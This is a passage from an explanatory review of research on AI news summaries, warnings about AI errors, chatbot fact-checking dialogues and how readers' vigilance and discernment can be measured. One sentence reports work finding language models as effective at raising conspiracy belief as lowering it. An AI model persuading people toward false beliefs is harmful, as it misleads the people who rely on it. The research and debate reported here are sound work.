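It is less certain whether the video made people more inclined to disbelieve. When Tulin and colleagues analysed the individual answers, people who had seen this video called more items fake, including genuine ones. Their odds of answering "fake" were 16% higher, or roughly four extra "fake" answers per hundred. But a measure of each person's overall bias did not differ significantly between the groups. The first analysis also treated about 7,200 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which can make a small difference seem more certain than it is.

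Even a slight increase in suspicion could do more harm than good. If 50 of the 1,000 news claims someone reads are false, rejecting an extra 4% of both true and false claims means rejecting two more false claims and 38 more true ones. Tulin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found that people are already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

The experiment doesn't show that AI literacy lessons in general are useless. The video it tested gave no advice on how to spot a fake, and the researchers had avoided items that were easy to judge. Most people who watched the video said it scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore". A lesson that also taught a method of checking might do better. The video was also about deliberate fakes, and people may react differently to a warning that a summary sometimes muddles its sources.

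### Less trust, more visits

Distrust could send readers towards more careful news outlets rather than away from journalism altogether. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. In one, readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which picture in each pair was made by AI. In the other, they saw similar pairs of real photos and had to say which countries they were taken in. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, and 88% of the geography questions right.

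The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in news by about 0.1 standard deviations, though their trust in the Süddeutsche fell only from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale that ends at 3. But over the next three days, they visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more than the geography group did. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the geography group. The figures on visits and cancellations cover the roughly 6,000 readers whose survey answers the researchers could match to the newspaper's records.

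To explain how trust can fall while use rises, Campante and colleagues assume that AI fakes make every outlet less reliable, but that careful outlets can limit the damage. Suppose the share of false stories rises from 2% to 3% in the Courier and from 10% to 25% on Eastmere Uncovered. A reader would be right to trust both less but prefer the Courier more strongly than before.

In slides from July 2026, Campante and colleagues report that the increase in visits was no longer statistically clear after the first five days. It came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, while light readers didn't change their habits. A further survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no effect on concern or trust. The difference in cancellations is more impressive, but keeping a subscription doesn't show that a reader checks claims, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone became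 better at judging news. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which stands to gain if fear of AI sells subscriptions.

This quiz is only indirect evidence that errors in AI news summaries raise demand for trusted outlets. In the quiz, the newspaper asked readers to tell fabricated pictures from real ones. But when an AI answer garbles a BBC story, some people hold the BBC responsible, as the survey by the BBC and Ipsos found. The effect on trust may depend largely on whom readers learn to blame. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* describes two experiments, not about AI, in which reading about misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. Most such coverage explicitly blames social media. The picture quiz gave readers no one in particular to blame, which may be why their trust fell in newspapers, broadcasters and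 social media alike.

### What people say they do when unsure

Interviews suggest that many people turn to the source when they can't judge the content. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* draws on 90 interviews in 2024 with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom, all of them active online. They said they judged doubtful material more by its source's reputation, its context and where it came from than by how real it looked. They adjusted their trust according to how much integrity they thought an institution had, rather than distrusting everything.

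This is a sensible response to a fake video, but it is harder to apply to an AI news summary. The summary may hide what these people look for, as the browser's bullet about Dunholt does.

The interviewees described their own vigilance as fragile and demanding. They admitted that AI could fool them, but thought other people were more vulnerable. Spearing and colleagues suggest a similar attitude as another reason their passage had so little effect. Readers who expect to notice misinformation may decide that a warning is meant for other people.

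### Warnings about a particular claim

Of the warnings in these experiments, correcting the claim itself is the best-supported way to change what people think of it. Explaining AI's flaws beforehand reliably lowers people's stated trust in AI, but its effect on their belief in a given claim is smaller and less certain. The standard disclaimer had no detectable effect on trust or belief. The picture quiz changed what readers said about the news and, for a while, how much of it they read, but nobody tested how they judged a claim.

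In the Eastmere summary, a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to the bullet about the council vote, which is right, and the one about forty people in hospital, which is wrong, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than the other. A note such as "This figure comes from a campaigner, and the hospital has not commented" would cast doubt only on the second.

A specific warning requires someone to find the error first. A fact-checker may never look at Dunholt, and software able to add the note could have written a better bullet in the first place. A general disclaimer can be written without finding any errors, so a company can put one under every answer at almost no cost.

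Prompting readers to check one specific thing might be a useful compromise. The browser could invite them to open the Courier's story and see who gave the figure of forty. It wouldn't have to verify the figure first. Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they liked broadly similar guidance, but that too is a stated attitude. A test would have to count how many readers opened the story, and how many still believed the figure after reading the ninth paragraph.

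## Does regular help from AI weaken readers' own ability to spot false news?

Readers who regularly open the Courier's stories to see who supplied a figure are practising a skill, and critics fear that people who leave such checks to software will lose it. But a tool can also leave the skill no better or worse. To tell the difference, researchers have to measure people's unassisted accuracy more than once and compare it with that of people who had no AI over the same period.

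### A month of conversations with a chatbot

A study from the MIT Media Lab provides the most direct evidence of a loss of skill in judging news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom through three sessions, two weeks apart.

In each session, participants first saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two generated by AI, and said which were real. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search Google. The chatbot tried to change the minds of participants who were wrong and supported those who were right. After up to nine exchanges about each item, participants judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

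Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items alone at the end of each session, their accuracy fell from one session to the next, and by week 4 it was 15.3 points lower than in week 0. Their accuracy on real items hardly changed, but on fake items it fell by about 13 points every two weeks.

This looks like a loss of discernment and not just a drop in general suspicion, which should have raised accuracy on the real items.

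The decline was smaller when accuracy was measured at the start of each session, before that day's help. Accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2.

Both scores behind the 15-point fall came from just after people had used the chatbot. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons), MIT's own article about the study, instead describes the fall as a decline from before the study started. The scores from the start of each session are a better guide to what people could do on an ordinary day, and they don't clearly show that anyone got worse.

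Rani and colleagues suggest that people grew tired or came to depend on the chatbot during each session, then partly recovered before the next. That may be right, but the evidence for recovery is also weak. A rough calculation from the standard errors shows that the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

### What else could explain the decline

The study's main weakness, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody did the same tasks without AI. Each session took about 40 minutes, and participants exchanged messages with the chatbot about nine times per item before reaching the final four headlines. Tiredness alone would lower accuracy in every session, so it would not explain a drop that grew over the month. But participants may also have lost interest as the novelty wore off and put less effort into the last part of each later session.

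The headlines could also explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers spread 49 items across the sessions, and each person judged only four new ones at the end of each session. If the fakes in week 4 happened to be more convincing, accuracy would have fallen without any change in people's ability. A group without AI would have revealed this, because its accuracy would have fallen too.

Of the 105 people who joined the study, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. These losses can't have caused the decline by themselves, because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout. But people willing to complete three long sessions may react to a chatbot differently from those who dropped out.

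Two other studies offer partial substitutes for the missing group. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people in a single session judged about 60% of items correctly alone, 90% with the chatbot, and 60% of new items once it was gone. One session therefore caused no measurable change in how well they judged items on their own. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that a group that received no lessons was about as good at detecting fake images after two weeks as at the start. That makes it a little less likely that people's performance falls simply because they take a similar test twice.

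The MIT study also can't show what happens when the AI is wrong, because the researchers removed the six of their 55 original items that the system misjudged, leaving only items it judged correctly. Signs of agreement with the chatbot in people's messages rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month. This may be growing dependence, but it was also a reasonable response to a chatbot that kept being right.

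Real fact-checking tools make mistakes that people tend to accept. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran two experiments in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about them, and rated them again. Correct answers made people trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot leaned towards the opposing political side. But people also changed their ratings significantly when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. This is over-reliance in the moment, and the experiments don't show whether it grows with use.

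Interview-style answers from the MIT participants are suggestive but hard to interpret, because admitting to passivity can be a sign of dependence or of noticing it. The researchers sorted all the participants into five types and classed 14 as "dependency developers", who gradually came to accept the chatbot's guidance passively. But the paper uses the same remarks by one participant, who admitted to being "fairly passive", to illustrate both this type and the "growing skeptics", who became more critical of AI.

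It is also uncertain how far this applies to AI news summaries. The chatbot argued with people about whether a story was real, whereas a summary usually just restates the story. Readers of a summary may therefore be less tempted to let the AI decide what they should believe. But participants in the study had to judge for themselves before they got any help, and someone who reads a short summary may never stop to judge whether the story is true.

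### Changing a belief and teaching a skill

The MIT researchers modelled their chatbot on one that had produced some of the most encouraging results on AI and false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation that averaged about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

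On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the chosen theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment, and 12.3 points more in another. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not significantly faded. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected their data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but they still report that belief fell by about 20%.

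This doesn't contradict the MIT study, because a person can give up a false belief without learning how to detect the next one. Suppose a chatbot shows someone in Eastmere the Dunholt hospital's records, and they stop believing that forty people were admitted. That correction may last for years, but when Eastmere Uncovered claims that a local school is full of asbestos, the hospital's records won't help them judge it. They would need to have learned a more general skill, such as asking who measured the asbestos, and to remember to use it without being reminded.

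People also seem to have learned facts more than methods from the conspiracy conversations. Rani and colleagues describe follow-up research in which the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving any evidence against their theory. Facts about one theory can change someone's mind about it, but most of them are irrelevant to other theories.

The conversations had some effect beyond the theory discussed, as belief in a set of 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points afterward. Participants may have learned to examine evidence more carefully, or they may have become a little more doubtful of anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. Either way, we would not know whether they had become better at judging ordinary news, which is mostly true.

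Lasting persuasion is useful only when the AI is right. Preliminary work by Costello's team, which He and colleagues cite, found that language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it."

### What happened when researchers included a group without AI

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on lasting skill. The researchers, based in Singapore, built an AI fact-checker and tested whether people who had used it could judge claims better ten days later, without access to it.

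The researchers randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One read an AI summary that gave a verdict on each claim and the evidence behind the verdict. Another used a guided version, choosing which checks to run, such as looking into the source or finding existing fact-checks, and saying what they thought after each. The third group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims however they normally would. The claims included a true rumour that the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" and a false one that the Obamas had sold a house to a former client of Jeffrey Epstein.

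The table shows the average share of claims that each group judged correctly.

| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| AI summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided AI | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own checking | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |

Both AI tools helped a great deal at first. But on new claims ten days later, the people who had used them did no better than those who had read unrelated news, and not clearly worse either. The experiment therefore gives no sign that a single session with AI damages people's judgement, though it isn't precise enough to rule out modest damage. By a rough calculation, the result for the AI summary is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about seven.

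The group that read unrelated news shows that people scored about 61% without help. If Churina and colleagues had tested only the AI groups, the fall from 84% to 61% could have looked like a large loss of skill.

The effect of the corrections also faded. After ten days, people who had read the AI summary were right 57.5% of the time on claims they had already seen, even though the tool had given them the answers. Costello and colleagues' participants stayed persuaded for longer, perhaps because they had used their own evidence to argue about a belief that mattered to them. Few people care as much about a minor rumour such as Duolingo's apology, and it is easy to forget whether such a rumour was true.

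The 77.1% for people who did their own checking is striking, and Churina and colleagues conclude that practising without AI builds a lasting skill better. A plausible explanation from psychology is that people often remember an answer better if they had to work it out, even when this makes them slower or less accurate at the time.

But this group's result is much less reliable than the other groups' results. The researchers recruited it separately, and only 46% of its members returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. If the people who returned were unusually good at the task, the group's true advantage would be smaller. When the researchers removed top scorers to allow for this possibility, the group's average fell to between 63% and 67%, which was no longer significantly higher than the other groups' averages.

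There are other reasons for doubt. This group could use any website or tool, so some people may have used a chatbot, but the researchers did not record what they used. People who searched the web in the first session may have done so again in the second, when they were supposed to judge the claims unaided. In the experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, but those articles were very recent, while fact-checkers had already checked nearly all of the claims here.

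It would also be surprising if one session of ordinary searching improved people's judgement by 16 points, since lessons meant to do this often have little lasting effect. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found no long-term effects from school lessons on misinformation. In the study of fake images, people who had received lessons no longer had a statistically significant advantage after two weeks. A lack of lasting improvement is therefore not unique to AI.

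Evidence that AI can weaken people's own abilities is stronger outside news. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance while they had it, but once it was removed, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and so miss the experience of working through something difficult.

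If the same is true of news, the loss of persistence might matter more than any loss of knowledge about how to check. Nobody makes a reader continue to the Courier's ninth paragraph or look for the hospital's side of the story, so someone who knows how to do both could still give up after the headline. But judging a headline takes less sustained effort than solving a mathematics problem, and these trials did not test whether people believed false claims.

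Rani and colleagues also point to a study of doctors who became worse at finding signs of cancer on their own after working with AI. That study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed. People who judge about 60% of claims correctly also have much less skill to lose than the doctors did.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

Danry, one of the lead researchers on the MIT study, argues in MIT's article that an AI that "tells" people the answer encourages them to rely on it, while one that "asks" them questions helps them learn to find the answer. The idea is attractive because a chatbot that asked "Who told the reporter about the forty patients?" would save readers some effort but leave the judgement to them.

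The MIT study offers some support. The researchers had a language model label the tactics the chatbot used, then checked whether each tactic was linked to how well people detected fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on new items afterwards. The correlation with later accuracy was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

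This was an exploratory analysis, and the link is fragile. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48 cases analysed, so the comparison depends heavily on the other eight. The result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested so many tactics that a few were likely to reach significance by chance.

More importantly, the guiding questions were not assigned at random. They were even more strongly linked (0.46) with people's accuracy before the conversations. Rani and colleagues suggest that questions in earlier sessions might have improved people's judgement in later ones. But the chatbot adapted to each person. It had to argue with people who were wrong, and may have had more room to ask questions when people were already right. In that case, people who were already good at judging news would have been asked more questions without learning anything from them.

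Experiments that test AI help phrased as questions have had mixed results. Rani and colleagues cite earlier research by Danry and others in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. But in *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit for fact-checking. They asked 98 people to judge 40 general-knowledge claims. Participants could then see advice in one of eight styles and change their answers.

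Advice improved accuracy when it stated the key evidence directly or explained the reasoning step by step. Probing questions did not improve accuracy, and people took about 18 seconds longer per claim with them than with direct evidence. For the false claim that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS, the question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" This might help readers, but only if they already know that Knight co-founded Nike.

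The experiment had only five claims for each style, and the researchers wrote the advice by hand, so better questions might have worked. It also measured accuracy only while the advice was on screen. If questions slow people down at first but teach them something, as the MIT analysis suggests, the benefit would have appeared later.

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor that defends a logical criticism over several turns. It asks learners for evidence, challenges their hidden assumptions, and offers counterarguments once they have made a complete case. It scored better than ordinary language models with simulated students and in ratings by 20 people. Those scores show that the tutor followed good teaching practices, but not that its students later recognised more bad arguments in the news.

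The guided version of Althea comes closest to testing whether this approach has lasting benefits. It prompted people for their own view at each stage, and they used more kinds of checks than those who read the AI summary, but they did no better ten days later. Using more kinds of checks did not predict later accuracy either. However, the tool didn't always let users reach the answer themselves. In one sample conversation, it reported that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated the Duolingo claim true, which left the user little to work out.

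### Practice with feedback

Feedback may be a more promising way to build skill than questions alone. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested whether people could recognise AI writing, rather than false news. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right identified 65.1% of texts correctly, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback. Some participants without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using a mistaken rule that feedback would have led them to drop.

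The MIT chatbot gave people feedback too, by assessing their first answers. But they discussed only 12 items with it in a month, and a long conversation about one picture may not teach a rule that works for others. They might have learned more from more items and shorter explanations.

A news app could offer this kind of practice. Before it showed its summary of the water story, it could ask readers which claim had the weakest support, then point them to the campaigner and the hospital's silence. This would work only if the app's answer was reliable. Readers would also need a mix of sound and unsound claims so that they didn't just learn to doubt everything.

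Many people may not want help that makes them work out the answer themselves. Sabouri and colleagues' participants especially disliked advice that asked them questions, and mostly preferred help that let them finish quickly. In the Althea experiment, people who had to judge unfamiliar claims without any tool gave their second session an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, while the average for every other set of sessions was at least 4.4. A company that chooses its design by user ratings would probably keep giving people the answer.

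## How can a change in vigilance be measured?

To measure whether a tool makes readers more vigilant, researchers can show people a mix of true and false stories and ask which are false. Satisfaction scores can't measure this, since people may like a tool that makes them worse at judging news. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of false stories that people call false, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of true stories that they call false.

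Suspicion pushes up both rates, whereas discernment widens the gap between them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, measures the two separately:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2*

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discernment, *d′*, is 0 for a reader who guesses and rises as the reader gets better at telling true stories from false ones. The threshold of suspicion, *c*, is negative for a reader who leans towards calling stories false and positive for one who leans towards believing them.

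Suppose a browser adds a summary button, and a month later its users catch 80% of false stories instead of 70% but also reject more true stories. The company could advertise the first change alone as a gain in vigilance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False stories called false (*H*) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| True stories called false (*F*) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| Threshold of suspicion (*c*) | 0.16 | −0.19 |

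At the start, *z*(*H*) is 0.524 and *z*(*F*) is −0.842, so *d′* is 1.37. A month later they are 0.842 and −0.468, and *d′* has slipped to 1.31. The users have become more suspicious and no more discerning. (Some researchers count a true story called true as the hit. That leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, which makes it easy to misread one study after reading another.)

*The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 881 psychological studies of fake news and found that 36.3% showed people only false stories, so those studies can't measure *F*.

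Researchers seem to have mistaken suspicion for discernment in early tests of Bad News, a browser game that teaches players how misinformation works by having them spread it. Players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of those experiments using signal detection methods. In all but two cases, the game had made people more suspicious without making them more discerning.

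### Choosing a score

Researchers often measure discernment by subtracting average belief in false items from average belief in true ones, as Guay, Berinsky and colleagues recommend in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (2023). Seabrooke and colleagues object that this difference still mixes discernment with suspicion. The reader in the example starts with a gap of 50 percentage points between *H* and *F*. If that reader became extremely suspicious, with *c* at −1 and *d′* still at 1.37, *H* would be 95% and *F* 62%. The gap would shrink to 33 points, which would look like a large loss of discernment even though discernment had not changed.

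One weakness of *d′* is that its formula assumes readers' doubts about true and false stories follow bell curves of equal width. When people rate stories on a scale, researchers can avoid this assumption by calculating the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true story higher than a randomly chosen false one. A result of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. Seabrooke and colleagues use this approach.

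The choice of score can determine whether a tool appears to work. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* tested several ways of showing readers that a statement was biased, then asked them to mark biased words themselves. Readers who had seen biased words highlighted later found 37% of biased words, compared with 25% in the control group, and more of their marks were correct. They scored higher on both *d′* and F1, which combines the share of biased words found with the share of marks that were correct. A gauge showing how much bias a statement contained improved F1 but had no clear effect on *d′*. F1 does not count the unbiased words that a reader correctly leaves unmarked.

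An average threshold can also hide opposite changes. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng recommend calculating *c* separately for stories that fit a person's beliefs and stories that don't. A summary tool might make opponents of the Eastmere council more suspicious of its announcements and less suspicious of its critics. Their overall *c* could stay the same while their judgement became more partisan.

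All these scores become unreliable when each person judges only a few items. If someone identifies every false item, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite, so researchers must use a lower number for *H*. Tulin and colleagues, who showed people four true and four false items, adjusted such rates by 0.01. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which is about spotting physical hazards, uses a correction that depends on the number of items and would turn four out of four into 0.875. A person who judged all eight news items correctly would have a *d′* of 4.65 with the first correction and 2.30 with the second.

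*Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true items and only two false ones per person. People correctly identified 79.2% of the false items but only 47.2% of the true ones. The paper reports a *d′* of 0.33, with a warning that this is approximate. Calculating *d′* directly from the average rates gives 0.74.

### Measuring behaviour

Researchers can also watch what readers do, or ask them about it. The table compares the main options.

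| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Belief ratings | Whether a person ends up believing a claim | Whether they would have questioned it without a prompt |
| Clicks on sources | An attempt to see the original | Why the person clicked, and checks that need no click |
| Reading time | Time available for thought | Whether the person was careful, confused or making tea |
| Eye tracking | Which words a person looks at, and some signs of effort | What the person concluded |
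| Sharing | Willingness to spread a story | Belief, since people share for other reasons |
| Self-report | Reasons and intentions | Habits that people forget or never notice |

These measures can give different results within a single experiment. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no note about the use of AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Trust, measured by a questionnaire and by decisions about subscribing, fell only with the detailed note. But people checked sources more often with either note, so using the questionnaire alone would have missed the effect of the one-line note.

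Reading time is somewhat related to judgement. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged 72.7% of headlines correctly at their own pace and 69.6% under time pressure. Time pressure made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but not more or less suspicious overall. Slower readers aren't necessarily more careful, though. In Qin and colleagues' highlighting experiment, the group that read for longer also relied on the AI more.

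Eye tracking measures where attention goes more precisely, but is just as hard to interpret. *True or false?* (2023) recorded how far people's pupils widened, a sign of mental effort, as they read headlines about COVID-19. Among true headlines, pupils widened more for those that contradicted the reader's beliefs, but among false headlines, they widened more for those that agreed with them. Wide pupils therefore aren't a simple sign of doubt.

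Sharing can be a misleading measure of belief. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* notes that the headlines people say they would share do receive more shares on Twitter, so stated intentions are some evidence of real sharing. But Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which Americans were good at judging whether political information was true, yet were about as willing to share false items as true ones. They were also more reluctant to share an item than to call it true. A researcher who measured only sharing would have concluded that these people were cautious and unable to tell true from false.

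Poor memory and a wish to look responsible can both distort self-reports, but a deeper problem is that people have nothing to report about a check they never made, as Kubsch observes. Someone who accepted the bullet point about forty people in hospital without thinking about it won't remember failing to question it.

### When acceptance is over-reliance

A reader who accepts 95 of a tool's 100 statements may be relying on it too much or about the right amount. To find out, researchers have to look at the statements that are wrong:

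*over-reliance = wrong statements accepted / wrong statements shown*

If ten of the tool's 100 outputs are wrong and the reader accepts six of those ten, the over-reliance rate is 60%. An experiment in which the tool is always right can't measure over-reliance, which is one limitation of the MIT chatbot study.

A reader who believes six of ten false claims when using an AI tool might have believed some of them anyway. If similar people who see the same claims without the tool believe four, the tool accounts for only two of the six. Researchers also need to count how many correct statements the reader rejects, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score for avoiding over-reliance.

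A false statement in an AI summary can come from the software or from the original article, and opening the article exposes only the errors the software introduced. If an experiment counts both kinds of error together, researchers can't tell whether readers trusted the software or the newspaper too much.

Readers may also miss an error because they don't know enough to spot it, rather than because they weren't vigilant. Kubsch proposes planting errors that contradict only what a particular person is known to know, so that a miss means the person failed to use that knowledge. This is demanding, because researchers must first find out what each person knows. It also doesn't measure whether people suspend judgement about unfamiliar claims, which is another good response.

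### Compared with what?

Whether a summary helps or harms depends on what it replaces. When Aslett and colleagues hid the source, people scored about 51% with the headline and opening and about 60% with the full text. If readers of an AI summary scored 55%, they would do about five points worse than readers of the full article and about four points better than readers of the headline and opening.

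If someone would otherwise have read nothing, researchers have to count the true beliefs that person gains from a summary as well as the false ones. Researchers could record what people read before their browser offered a summary button, then see what the summaries replaced, to learn which comparison matters most.

An AI summary and a human editor's summary usually differ in wording and accuracy as well as authorship. To learn how readers react to AI itself, researchers can therefore give everyone the same text and change only the named author, as Spearing and colleagues did.

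Most experiments also give each group the same number of stories, so they don't test the main argument for summaries, which is that summaries free attention for judging sources. If this is true, the benefit should appear in what readers do with the time they save. A fairer test would give every group 20 minutes and let people decide whether to read more stories, open sources or stop early.

There is little research to draw on. At most about one in eight of the studies that Webster and colleagues reviewed showed people full articles. The rest mainly used headlines, short texts and imitation social media posts.

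### When false stories are rare

Experiments often make half the items false so that researchers have plenty of true and false ones. Only 8.1% of the studies reviewed by Webster and colleagues showed people more real news than fake, although real news is far more common in daily life.

The mix of true and false stories changes what counts as an improvement. In an experiment with 50% false stories, the accuracy of people using the invented summary button would fall from 75% to 74%. If 50 of every 1,000 stories are false, it would fall from 79.5% to 68.6%, because being more suspicious, they would catch five more false stories but reject 114 more true ones. Guay and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore give true stories more weight, provided they say so before collecting the data.

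The share of fake items in a test also affects how well people spot them. Webster and colleagues describe an experiment by Orchinik and others in which either 20% or 80% of headlines were fake. People were worse at spotting whichever kind was less common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among people labelling non-news data. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment where only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in that case. Because good AI summaries contain few errors, a test with many errors may make readers look more alert than they would be at home.

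*Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (Butler, Prike and Ecker, 2024) came closer to ordinary conditions. The researchers built an imitation social media feed in which 1,387 people could scroll past posts without responding. False headlines made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the posts, and the most realistic feed also included holiday pictures and other personal posts. Some people first read a reminder to consider accuracy. The reminder improved people's choices about what to share in the feeds with fewer false headlines, an effect that an experiment with only the usual half-and-half mix would have missed. The researchers had expected any difference to favour the feed with the most false headlines.

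### Readers who know it is a test

Butler and colleagues' reminder is close to what most experimenters tell all their participants. Asking whether a headline is true invites people to doubt it. Tulin and colleagues cite research suggesting that, without a prompt, people consider whether information is true less than 10% of the time in everyday interactions.

Asking people to judge whether headlines are real may also make them suspicious. The review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* describes two experiments in which half the headlines were real but people marked only 44.6% and 40% as real. It suggests that the experiments may have made people wary by alerting them to fakes. If so, a researcher could mistake an effect of the questionnaire for an effect of the news.

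Testing vigilance at the start of a study may make all participants more vigilant for the rest of it, including the group without AI. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, 172 people first rated headlines for either interest or truthfulness. People tend to find a headline more believable when they have seen it before, but this effect was weaker for those who had first rated truthfulness.

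Kubsch proposes planting errors in a task that people are doing for another reason and recording whether they question the errors. The proposal is for science students working with an AI partner, but it would suit news too. For example, a researcher could ask people to plan a visit to Eastmere and see whether they look into the hospital admissions before recommending the tap water. The method fails if people notice the errors and guess that the researcher is testing whether they check.

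### Tools that readers choose

Comparing people who use AI summaries with people who don't is easy but misleading, because the groups differ in other ways. Xia and colleagues note that getting news through AI is growing fastest among younger people. The meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* found that older people are better at telling true headlines from false ones and more inclined to call headlines false. Users of AI summaries could therefore seem less discerning and more trusting than other people even if the summaries had no effect.

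Random assignment prevents self-selection, but forcing people to use a tool they would never choose is artificial. A compromise is to offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of participants and compare the two halves, whether or not people used it. This estimates the effect of a company adding an optional button, although people who ignore the button dilute the effect.

The products also change faster than researchers can publish, so a study should at least save every summary that participants saw and record the software version. It will stay useful for longer if it tests a feature instead of a brand. For example, it could test whether readers judge a claim better when the summary identifies who made it.

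### How many readers are enough?

Suppose that 60% of judgements are correct without a tool and 65% with it. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* is 0.60 and *p₂* is 0.65. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With one judgement per person, the answer is about 1,470 people per group. Many of the experiments on AI and news have had fewer than 200 people in total.

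Asking each person for more judgements helps, but the benefit is limited because someone who believes one fake story tends to believe others. With 20 judgements per person and a weak correlation of 0.05 between the same person's answers, a study would need about 143 people per group, compared with 73 if the answers were uncorrelated. Adding people also can't make up for having too few stories, since four unusually convincing fakes will mislead people in a large sample just as they would in a small one.

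Other problems push the number up:

- If only 40% of people use the tool when offered it, a gain of five points among users becomes two points for the whole group. Detecting that with one judgement each takes about 9,300 people per group.
- If the researchers' own verdicts are wrong for a random 10% of stories, the same gain of five points shows up as four, and the study needs about 2,350 people per group. This is a realistic worry, because Aslett and colleagues' professional fact-checkers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
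- Finding out whether highlighting changes the effect of summaries means comparing two differences. If they differ by five points, the study needs about four times as many people in total as a simple comparison of two groups.

### A possible trial

A trial could deal with many of these problems by using an imitation news app for an invented town like Eastmere. Participants would read 40 stories over two weeks and write a short weekly note for a friend who is about to move there. The note would give them a reason to read without prompting them to look for falsehoods.

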